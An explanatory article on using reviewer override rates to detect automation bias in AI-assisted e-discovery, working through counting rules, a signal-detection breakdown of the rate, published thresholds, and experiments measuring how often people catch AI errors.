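# Reviewer override rates as a signal of automation bias in AI-assisted document review

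## AI-assisted document review, overrides and automation bias

In AI-assisted document review, a model makes a suggestion about each document, and a person accepts or changes the suggestion. Lawyers use this method in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Discovery of electronic documents is called e-discovery. The models label documents as relevant or not, extract facts such as dates, flag messages that lawyer-client privilege may protect, and write summaries. Auditors, insurers and government offices can use similar systems for their own paperwork.

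An organisation can easily calculate how often its reviewers change the model's suggestions if the software logs what they do with each one. Managers watch this rate for signs that reviewers have stopped checking. Their concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available.

### From document to logged decision

Suppose a manufacturer is in court over a supply contract, and its lawyers have 10,000 emails and attachments. They want a relevance label for every document and the effective date of each contract or amendment.

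Relativity's *aiR for Review*, a help page from a large supplier of e-discovery software, compares instructing the model to training a human reviewer. The user explains the case, hands over the documents, checks the results, and explains again whatever the software misunderstood. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, last modified in September 2026, the model reviews documents one at a time and gives each a predicted label, a score from 0 to 4, a written rationale, a note on what could reverse the prediction, and up to five supporting passages from the text. Documents scored as not relevant usually have no passages, so a reviewer who doubts such a label has to read the document unaided.

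A reviewer opens an email that the model has labelled relevant, reads it and keeps the label. The next item is an amendment for which the model has extracted the date of signature, 3 March, as the effective date. A clause on the second page puts the amendment into force on 1 April, so the reviewer enters that date instead. The system logs the model's value, the final value, the reviewer's name and the time.

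The correction to the date is an override, which is a reviewer's recorded change to or rejection of an AI output before the output takes effect. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI outputs reviewed, for a stated output type, reviewer and period.

The word "reviewed" in that definition causes the most trouble in practice. Relativity keeps the model's predictions and the human coding in separate fields, which makes them easy to compare, but a team that is happy with its instructions to the model can also copy predictions into the coding fields in bulk. If our lawyers copied 5,000 labels this way and their report counted them all as accepted outputs, the override rate would drop sharply even though nobody had looked at any of them.

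### What goes into the count

The same week of work can produce very different override rates. Suppose a lawyer receives 1,000 outputs, each with a relevance label and an issue tag such as "pricing" or "delivery". The lawyer opens 800 and accepts the other 200 unopened. Of the 800, the lawyer reverses the relevance label on 24 and changes only the issue tag on another 40. The following week, a senior colleague working in a spreadsheet corrects 16 more outputs that the lawyer had opened and accepted.

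| What counts as a change | Number | Share of the 800 opened | Share of the 1,000 queued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relevance labels only | 24 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Every edit made in the tool | 64 | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Every edit, plus later corrections | 80 | 10.0% | 8.0% |

Depending on the counting rule, a manager could report a rate anywhere from 2.4% to 10% without misstating any event. This range matters most when someone compares teams or years that used different rules.

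Commercial tools differ in what they count. DISCO's *Leveraging the Quality Control Feature* describes a check on samples of earlier review decisions in which any change to a tag, note or redaction counts as an "overturn", so a reworded note can count as much as a reversed privilege call. Relativity's *Navigating the aiR for Review dashboard* describes a narrower count of "conflicts", documents on which the reviewer's coding and the model's prediction disagree, with separate totals for documents the model predicted relevant and not relevant. A document that no reviewer has coded cannot show a conflict, so dividing conflicts by all the documents the model analysed understates disagreement until coding is finished.

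The senior colleague's 16 corrections are evidence about the first review, but an override log will not contain them. They are not overrides, because the outputs had already taken effect. Software development offers a rough idea of how many later changes such a log can miss. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers accepted AI suggestions easily but eventually kept only 52% of them. The figure does not carry over to legal review, because programmers rewrite code for many reasons besides error, but it does show that initial acceptance can be a poor guide to what people later think of the output.

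### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it with software that advises doctors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In document review, this means that a reviewer relies on the AI's label instead of reading the document.

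Defined this way, automation bias is a fault in how a person reaches a decision, and the decision may still be right. A reviewer who accepts 100 labels unread has the habit whether the model got all 100 right or only 90. The habit causes errors only when labels are wrong, and finding those labels takes some independent knowledge of the right answer. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its article on human oversight. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the bias will be hard to prove in a given case, partly because nobody can establish the unbiased outcome for many decisions. Relevance is a good example, since two competent lawyers can read the same email and disagree about whether it is relevant.

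*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from the bias. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it against other information. Our reviewer would have made one by accepting 3 March as the effective date. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If the model extracts only three of a contract's four deadlines, a reviewer who checks those three carefully but never looks for another makes an omission error.

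Omission errors are a substantial part of automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants wrote prescriptions with software alerts. When the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no such software, apparently because they took the lack of an alert to mean there was no error. When the software was wrong, they also made more omission than commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions.

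An override rate can reflect commission errors, though only indirectly. Each time a reviewer accepts a wrong output, the rate ends up lower than careful review would have made it. The rate can't reflect errors in documents the model never surfaced, because reviewers have no chance to override them. If the manufacturer's lawyers send reviewers only the documents predicted "relevant", the rate will be the same whether the model wrongly discarded one email or a thousand.

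Which errors fall in that blind spot depends on how the team sets up the queue. If the lawyers also send reviewers a sample of "not relevant" predictions, reviewers can override the wrong ones in that sample. Likewise, if a reviewer adds the missing fourth deadline, the override rate will include that correction only if the software logs additions as edits.

Override rates also depend on how much effort a correction takes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Many review screens let a person accept a suggestion with one click but ask for a typed reason with every change. Managers who add this step to learn more about overrides may therefore reduce the number of overrides.

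### How the overturn rate changed its meaning

Lawyers counted how often they reversed machine decisions before anyone applied language models to discovery, and they used the count to judge the machine. *Workflow for Computer-Assisted Review in Relativity* (2012), a white paper from kCura, which later renamed itself Relativity, describes a hypothetical case with 500,000 documents. Expert lawyers code 500 of them, chosen at random, as responsive (covered by the other side's request) or non-responsive. The software compares the remaining documents with those examples and suggests codes for most of them. After further rounds of training, the experts check a random sample of the software's coding and agree or disagree with each decision. An "overturn report" then lists the decisions they reversed, along with the example document that led to each mistake. kCura presented the report as a way to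 see how well the software had done. If the results were poor, the remedy was to fix the examples and train the software again.

A year later, the computer scientist Grossman (2013) defined the overturn rate in *Measuring and Validating the Effectiveness of Relativity Assisted Review*. An overturn occurs when a subject-matter expert changes the category that the software gave a document. In Grossman's example, the software marks 100 documents in a sample of 1,000 as responsive and the experts find that 10 of the 100 are not, so the overturn rate is 10%. Dividing the same 10 reversals by the whole sample would give 1%. The software's precision, the share of documents marked responsive that really are, is 90%. Grossman treated "overturn" as a friendlier word for ratios such as precision and recall (the share of all responsive documents that the software finds).

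An expert reviewer's disagreement with the software shows a software error only if the reviewer is right. Grossman's test used about 20,000 documents from the Enron email collection that human assessors had already judged, so the results could be checked against those judgments. Over successive rounds, precision on responsive documents rose from 59.5% to 79.49%. A legal team in the middle of a case has only its own reviewers' judgments, and it counts their disagreements with the software as software errors.

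In 2013 this was a fairly safe assumption, because a small number of experts checked limited samples specifically to find mistakes. Practitioners therefore saw a low number of overturns as a good sign. Relativity's *How CDS Saved Hundreds of Attorney Hours with Assisted Review*, a marketing case study, reports a "very low overturn rate" for non-responsive documents after five training rounds, with reviewers agreeing with the software close to 90% of the time. When asked for a benchmark, Relativity said that none would suit every case, and that teams often set a target range before a review and judged after each round whether they had reached it.

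Overturns also came to be used to grade human reviewers. In 2022 CDS, a legal services company, was promoting a tool that tracked how often each reviewer's coding was reversed, so that managers could spot skilled reviewers and make staffing decisions. Judging the first reviewer this way still meant trusting whoever reversed the coding.

Language models have since replaced the older software. Relativity's *Report sample-based statistics* lists overturn results among the reports for a feature the company has deprecated. The conflicts on Relativity's newer dashboard serve a similar purpose, but they are used mainly to improve the instructions given to the model. Relativity does not display them once a team has applied its finished instructions to the larger document set, which is when a manager worried about inattentive reviewers would want them.

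Writers on AI oversight have begun to use override rates to assess the person doing the overriding. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose tracking "override signatures" for people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. If a supervisor disagrees with the agent less over time, or less as the work grows more complex, they take this to suggest growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. Theirs is a position paper and does not test whether falling disagreement has that cause. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and is open to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. For example, a reviewer who knows that a low override rate looks bad could raise it by changing a few harmless tags.

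*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also includes rejection and correction rates among the things to check before believing that human supervision is real, but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) undermines the 2013 equation by pointing out that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that what was accepted is correct.

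ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* notes that an override rate that stays below 5%, where some disagreement would be expected, may indicate either rubber-stamping or a highly accurate AI. No fixed threshold can separate the two, since a 5% floor would cast suspicion on every diligent reviewer of a model that errs once in a hundred documents.

Grossman's reading works if reviewers check with steady care, because changes in the override rate then come from the model. Mitchell and colleagues propose a reading that works if the model and the documents stay much the same, so that changes come from the reviewer. In practice, the reviewer's care, the model and the documents can all change in the same month, and the log records only the result. Twenty overrides in 1,000 labels could come from a reviewer who caught all 20 of the model's mistakes, or from one who caught a tenth of 200. The log alone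 therefore can't show whether a low or falling override rate means that the AI is good or that nobody is checking.

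## What an override rate is made of

Every output that a reviewer checks is either wrong or correct by the agreed standard, and the reviewer either overrides it or accepts it. Every overridden output is therefore either a wrong one that the reviewer caught or a correct one that the reviewer changed anyway.

How many come from each place depends on three quantities. The AI error rate, e, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Together they give the override rate, O:

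O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The term e·d is the share of all reviewed outputs that were wrong and that reviewers caught. Since 1 − e is the share of outputs that are correct, (1 − e)·f is the share that were correct and that reviewers changed. This breakdown doesn't depend on how reviewers behave, so it holds for any log, as long as people can agree on which outputs were wrong. If the software logs every edit, f also includes harmless changes, such as rewording an accurate summary.

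### The same rate from different causes

Suppose the lawyers in the supply-contract case review 1,000 relevance labels. The model gets 10% of them wrong, and the lawyers override 80% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones. They catch 80 of the 100 wrong labels and needlessly change 18 of the 900 correct ones. That makes 98 overrides, a rate of 9.8%, and leaves 20 wrong labels uncorrected.

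The override rate then falls to 5.1%. This would happen if a new version of the model got only 4% of labels wrong and the lawyers worked as before. It would also happen if the model stayed the same and the lawyers' detection rate dropped to about 33%.

| | e | d | f | O | Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 20 |
| Better model, same reviewers | 4% | 80% | 2% | 5.1% | 8 |
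| Same model, weaker detection | 10% | 33% | 2% | 5.1% | 67 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the lawyers let through 8 wrong labels with the better model and 67 with the weaker checking. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because even a log of a million labels would give a very precise value of O but still leave one equation with three unknowns.

At an override rate of 5.1%, reviewers caught at most 51 wrong labels per 1,000, because each catch requires an override. Fewer needless changes alone can't explain the fall, since with e and d unchanged the rate would still be 8% if f were zero. But the number of overrides sets no useful limit on how many of the 949 accepted labels are wrong.

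If the AI error rate e is known from another source, such as a blind second review of a sample, the override rate sets an upper limit on d. Since f can't be negative, d can't be larger than O divided by e. If the model gets 10% of labels wrong and reviewers override 5.1% of all labels, they catch at best 51% of the errors. Once e is known, a low override rate can therefore prove that checking is poor. False overrides might account for much of a high rate, so it doesn't prove that checking is good. For example, a reviewer who overrides one label in ten at random will have a rate of about 10% however accurate the model is.

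The total override rate can be misleading, as an experiment on used-car prices shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in German car listings were reasonable, with advice from a language model. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was wrong exactly 25% of the time. Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials. Overrides of wrong advice made up 9.7 percentage points of that total and overrides of correct advice made up 20.8, so the detection rate was about 39% and the false override rate about 28%.

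About two-thirds of the overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so participants would have done better by accepting everything. The 30.5% override rate alone could be mistaken for careful people correcting a weak model. Participants were members of the public rather than trained reviewers, so the particular rates don't transfer to a law firm, but the same arithmetic applies there.

### Ability to spot errors and readiness to object

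A reviewer's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or because they have become less willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, can be used to separate these two causes.

We can model each label as arousing some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong labels tend to arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but some wrong labels look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer overrides a label when the suspicion passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how different wrong and correct labels look to the reviewer.

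Sensitivity and the criterion can both be calculated from d and f. Sensitivity is z(d) − z(f), where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the lawyers' 80% and 2%, that is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. Sensitivity is usually written d′, which is different from the detection rate d. The criterion is minus half the sum of the same two z values, here about 0.6, and a positive number means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

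When sensitivity improves and the criterion stays the same, the detection rate d rises and the false override rate f falls, so the override rate can rise or fall. If training raised the lawyers' detection rate to 90% and cut their false override rate to 0.5%, their override rate would fall from 9.8% to just under 9.5%, even though they had become clearly better at the job.

A change in how readily lawyers object moves d and f in the same direction. Suppose the lawyers' sensitivity stays at 2.9 but they become more reluctant to object, and the override rate falls to 5.1%. Their detection rate would then be about 50% and their false override rate about 0.2%. Per 1,000 labels, they would miss about 50 wrong ones and change only 2 correct ones.

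Now suppose a partner tells them to be more suspicious, and their criterion drops from 0.6 to zero. They catch about 93% of errors, but they also change about 7% of correct labels, and the override rate rises to 15.9%. The number of wrong labels they miss falls from 20 to 7, while the number of correct labels they change rises from 18 to about 66. That trade is worth making only if a missed error does at least roughly four times as much harm as a wrongly changed label. This may well be true for privilege, where an email sent to the other side by mistake can do lasting damage. The trade is much harder to justify for routine relevance labels.

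A high override rate can be a bad sign, partly because reviewers may be overriding correct answers. With a yes-or-no label, overriding a correct answer always makes it wrong, so review reduces total errors only if e·d (the model's error rate times the detection rate) is larger than (1 − e)·f (the model's accuracy times the false override rate). A reviewer who overrides too readily therefore does more harm as the model improves. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate for review to reduce errors. When the model is wrong 1% of the time, it has to be more than 99 times as high.

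A lawyer who would label 85% of documents correctly without help can still improve on a model that gets 90% right, by overriding it only when the mistake is obvious. *Human in the Loop* (2026), from the software company Kovrr, rightly warns that frequent mistaken overrides add errors, but it goes too far in claiming that oversight adds value only where the reviewer is more accurate than the model.

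The four screen designs in the car-price experiment changed participants' readiness to object far more than their ability to tell when the model was wrong. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. The model was equally accurate for both groups, but the override rate was 35.1% in the first and 25.9% in the second. The detection rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and the false override rate from 32.2% to 22.6%. Sensitivity was low in both groups, at roughly 0.3 and 0.4, while the criterion rose from about 0.3 to about 0.6. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays made people agree more without improving their sense of when to agree.

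Participants with the fuller display still made more correct decisions overall, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, because the advice they were now accepting was usually right. But they also accepted more wrong advice, so a manager who relies on reviewers to catch the model's mistakes would not welcome the lower override rate, as a manager who cares about total accuracy would.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the opposite direction, though their reviewers were language models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had reached them, and others with a long account of the checks it had supposedly made. The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations either way, but they rejected 60% of the good ones with the longest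 accounts, up from 39% with none. Almost all of the change was in the criterion, with very little in sensitivity.

In that experiment the overall rejection rate rose from about 69% to 80%, and nearly all the extra rejections were of correct work. In the version that produced these figures, the customer reviews supplied as evidence did not name the restaurant they described, and the missing name was cited in about 60% of the mistaken rejections. Adding the names cut mistaken rejections sharply. A high override rate can therefore result from a screen that makes outputs hard to check. Nobody has shown that human reviewers respond to long accounts in the same way.

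*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance too often measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so miss changes in how much evidence people want before they decide. An override rate measures agreement, so it misses these changes too.

Signal detection theory assumes the reviewer looks at everything, which limits its use in document review. Consider a lawyer who reads 52% of the labelled documents with full care and accepts the rest unread. The detection rate falls to 42% and the false override rate to 1%, because both shrink in proportion to the share of documents read. The override rate is again 5.1%, with 58 wrong labels accepted per 1,000. The lawyer's judgment is unchanged on the documents that get read, but a signal detection analysis would show lower sensitivity and more reluctance to object. Retraining would not help this lawyer, though more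 time per document might.

### Where the fixed thresholds come from

Guidance for managers often skips all this and offers limits. ThinkTech's 5% is one of several such numbers in circulation, and they don't agree.

| Source | Too low | Healthy | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Intelligence | below 2–3% | not given | above 20–30% |
| Censinet | below 5% | not given | not given |
| 4Spot Consulting | below 5% or 10% | 10–30% | above 40% |
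| MIF Explorer | below 10% | 20–40% | above 60% |

Standard Intelligence's *Operational oversight*, guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act, treats a persistently low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and a persistently high one as a sign that the model is poorly suited to its setting. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, applies its limit to "complex tasks". 4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026) treats rates under 10% as a sign that recruiters aren't really reviewing and rates under 5% as the trigger for a coaching conversation. MIF Explorer's *User Override Rate* is an entry in an online library of product metrics.

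None of the four cites a study for its numbers. Censinet credits its 5% to *The Physician AI Handbook* but names no research behind the figure. The others state their limits without a source, although 4Spot Consulting adds that the right range depends on the tool and the role, and tells firms to establish their own baseline in the first 90 days.

4Spot Consulting and MIF Explorer measure different things. 4Spot Consulting counts recommendations that a recruiter reversed or meaningfully modified before acting on them. MIF Explorer counts changes that users make after first accepting an output, and divides by the number of outputs accepted. A team that took its counting rule from one and its threshold from the other would be comparing its rate with a threshold meant for a different measure.

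The formula shows how a 5% minimum override rate can wrongly flag good reviewers when the model is accurate. If the model errs on 1% of labels, a reviewer who catches 95% of the errors and changes 0.5% of the correct labels has an override rate of 1.4% and misses one error in every 2,000 labels. Even a reviewer who caught every error would reach 5% only by also changing 40 correct labels in every 1,000 reviewed.

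The same floor is falsely reassuring when the model is poor. If 30% of labels are wrong and the reviewer catches only a quarter of them, while changing 2% of the correct ones, the override rate is 8.9%, which looks acceptable even though 225 wrong labels per 1,000 go through.

Upper limits fail in the same two ways. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a nervous reviewer catches 90% of its errors but also changes 20% of its correct outputs. The override rate is 23.5%, so a manager with a 20% limit would think the system was failing, even though about four-fifths of the overrides were unnecessary. A model that is wrong 40% of the time can stay under the same limit. If its reviewer catches 40% of the errors and changes 2% of the correct outputs, the override rate is 17.2%, and the reviewer misses 240 errors per 1,000 outputs.

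In Mishra and colleagues' data, which come from real people, the overall override rate was 30.5%. That is just above 4Spot Consulting's healthy range and well inside MIF Explorer's, where it supposedly means that users "are engaged and correcting". Yet those users made the results worse than the model's advice alone.

MIF Explorer's own example shows a problem with its lower limit, the 10% override rate below which it recommends investigating. In the example, a content generator has an override rate of 12%, but an audit finds factual errors in 35% of the outputs nobody edited. Even if all 120 overrides per 1,000 outputs were of wrong outputs, users caught only about 28% of the wrong outputs. The entry's advice to audit a sample of accepted outputs is much better than its thresholds.

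Some guidance sets no fixed limits on override rates. *Article 14 — The Human in the Loop* uses the override rate as a diagnostic, and treats a low rate as suspicious only when it comes with high volumes, short review times and no visible reasoning. CED Clinic's *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need* lists several explanations for a high rate besides a bad tool, including poor training, badly timed alerts and distrust of helpful advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has staff read clusters of overrides as one signal among many, alongside error patterns, software updates and workload.

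A threshold makes more sense when a team derives it from a known error rate. If a sample check shows that the model gets 10% of labels wrong, and the lawyers want at least 80% of errors caught, an override rate below 8% means reviewers are missing the target. For a model that gets 1% wrong, the threshold is 0.8%. Both numbers are only minimums, because a careless reviewer can exceed them by making needless changes.

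### When relying on the AI is justified

A reviewer who overrides less as the model improves may be behaving sensibly. A reviewer who knows that the model gets 10% of labels wrong should put the odds that a label is correct at 9 to 1 before opening the document. If overriding a correct label is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the reviewer should override only when the evidence in the document favors a different label by more than 9 to 1. For a model that gets 1% of labels wrong, that threshold is 99 to 1.

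In signal detection theory, this leaning towards the system is part of the best possible strategy. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the ideal user of a system that sorts items into two classes has two thresholds, one for each answer the system might give. In document review, the lawyer should need less evidence to call an email relevant if the model has already called it relevant. The thresholds also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a wrong label is 20 times as bad as changing a correct one, the strength of evidence needed to override the model with the 1% error rate falls from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

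People may rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. They rejected so much wrong advice partly because they rejected most advice that contradicted them. For the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so accepting more of its advice would have helped.

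These results may not apply to reviewers of pre-labelled documents. In at least two of the datasets, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them more likely to keep their own, whereas most reviewers see the label first. Still, Berger and colleagues' model supports the general point that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

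Researchers want people to show "appropriate reliance" on AI, but some common measures record only how far people follow its advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale. Neither measure reflects whether the advice was good, and an override rate doesn't either.

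To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers need to know the right answer and, ideally, what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes. When the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the original answer is incorrect self-reliance. An override log can't show which outcome occurred because it doesn't record what the lawyer would have decided without the label.

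Definitions also differ on what makes reliance appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a demanding definition, in which people must be able to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Under this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is merely complying.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging reliance by how each case turns out, since a person can't know in advance which outputs will be wrong. It proposes "strategy-graded" reliance, under which deferring to the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. The lawyer who accepted 3 March as the effective date over-relied if we grade by outcome. If we grade by strategy, whether the lawyer over-relied depends on whether the model generally reads such clauses better than the lawyer does. It probably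 doesn't when the correct date is stated plainly on the second page.

Strategy-graded reliance is the fairer standard for judging an individual, because bad luck doesn't count against them. It is less useful to an organisation that presents human review as a safeguard. A reviewer who accepts every output detects no errors, even if accepting is the sensible strategy, so the final error rate is the model's. If deference is the best strategy for some type of output, it would be more honest to stop calling that step a review, and the lawyers' time would be better spent on documents where they can improve the result.

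The definition of automation bias depends on the same judgment, because it refers to accepting output without *enough* checking, and how much is enough varies with the error rate and the stakes. Suppose a model gets 1% of labels wrong and a careful read takes three minutes. Reading 1,000 documents takes 50 hours and, at a detection rate of 80%, catches 8 errors, or about one every six hours. Few clients would pay for that on marginal relevance labels, but many would if each error might result in a privileged email going to the other side. A lawyer who skims has good reason to rely on the model in the first case but is checking too little in the second, even if the override rate is the same in both.

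Justified reliance can also become unjustified without anyone deciding on it. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. If clinicians rarely see a model make a mistake, they may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. If the same happens in document review, the error rate e and the detection rate d are not independent, and a better model may lower the detection rate. If the lawyers' model improved from 10% wrong to 4% wrong while their detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, the override rate would fall from 9.8% to 3.9%, but they would accept the same number of wrong labels, 20 per 1,000.

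## How often reviewers catch AI errors in experiments

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch AI errors by giving them outputs the researchers know are wrong, but a law firm in the middle of a case seldom knows which outputs are wrong. Many of these experiments have tested doctors, but there is little evidence on lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys research on legal AI and finds that new studies appear slowly and measure different things, such as errors in commercial research tools and law professors' preferences between AI and human answers. Neither measurement shows how often lawyers catch a wrong label, so estimates for document review have to come largely from other kinds of work.

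### A system that gets steadily worse

In a trial, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to judge 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI suggesting an answer for each (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its suggestions by hand so that they were right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra hint that something had broken.

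The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so a correct answer required overriding the AI, and 58% is the rate at which the physicians caught its errors. That rate is low, since random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about 50% of the time.

Few participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 said so when asked directly. Their override rate would have given a clearer warning. The reported accuracy implies that they overrode between 9% and 29% of the suggestions in the first block, depending on how many of the AI's few mistakes they caught. In the last block they overrode 58%, so a manager watching the log would have seen the rate at least double.

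Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people examine the evidence before a suggestion can sway them. It showed no sign of a benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first overrode 52% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation among individuals, that gap is only weak evidence that forcing does harm.

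Among participants who answered before seeing the advice, initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the later errors came from giving up correct answers. But their confidence in those initial answers had fallen. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Real systems rarely fail this fast or this completely, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to say what caused the results in the last block. A heart murmur is also harder to verify than a date, which a lawyer can check by pointing to the clause that settles it. Borderline relevance calls are more like the heart murmur. Cognitive forcing might still help measure reliance in document review. If the software hides the label until the lawyer has decided, it records the lawyer's unaided decision, which an ordinary override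 log doesn't.

### How a suggestion moves an expert's answer

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated this share in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

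Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 crossed the 25% line to agree with its advice. In 29 of those cases the expert moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 38 from a right answer to a wrong one. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error was 13.6 percentage points when experts worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. The same advice can therefore improve estimates overall while causing more yes-or-no errors than it corrects. The yes-or-no result matters more for relevance labels.

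Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This is not the share of wrong advice that experts accepted, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right, and the 38 changes exclude cases where the expert and the AI were both wrong from the start. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency, since the experiment had no group that made the estimates twice without the AI.

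An expert whose judgment moves closer to an AI's suggestion may be deferring to AI in particular or to any answer already on the page. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested these two explanations with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. A fair mark was 8 for teachers whose list showed four correct answers and 2 for those whose list showed one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

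When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, teachers' marks were almost two points from the fair mark, and believing that the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague made no detectable difference.

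These results suggest that the AI label explains only a small part of the problem. The harsh mark was three points off, and teachers who believed a colleague had given it were still off by almost half that, even though the correct mark was easy to work out from the list. In document review, reviewers generally know that a model produced the labels, so the comparison matters most when a senior lawyer checks a junior's decisions. The senior lawyer may defer to those decisions nearly as much as the junior deferred to the model.

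The teachers were more likely to let a harsh mark stand when it came from an AI, and lawyers might likewise accept a model's cautious "privileged" label more readily than a permissive "not privileged" one. This is a guess based on a different profession, but a firm could test it by measuring separately how often reviewers catch each kind of wrong label.

### Checking figures, notes and citations

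The closest of these experiments to document review is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the study with 2,784 annotators described in the *International AI Safety Report*. On each screen, online workers saw a table from a company report and one greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on a similar task.

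Participants caught 82% of the values with errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong cell, such as another year's figure. But they caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule about which emissions counted, even though the rules were on every screen. Only 21% of participants correctly handled one value that was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

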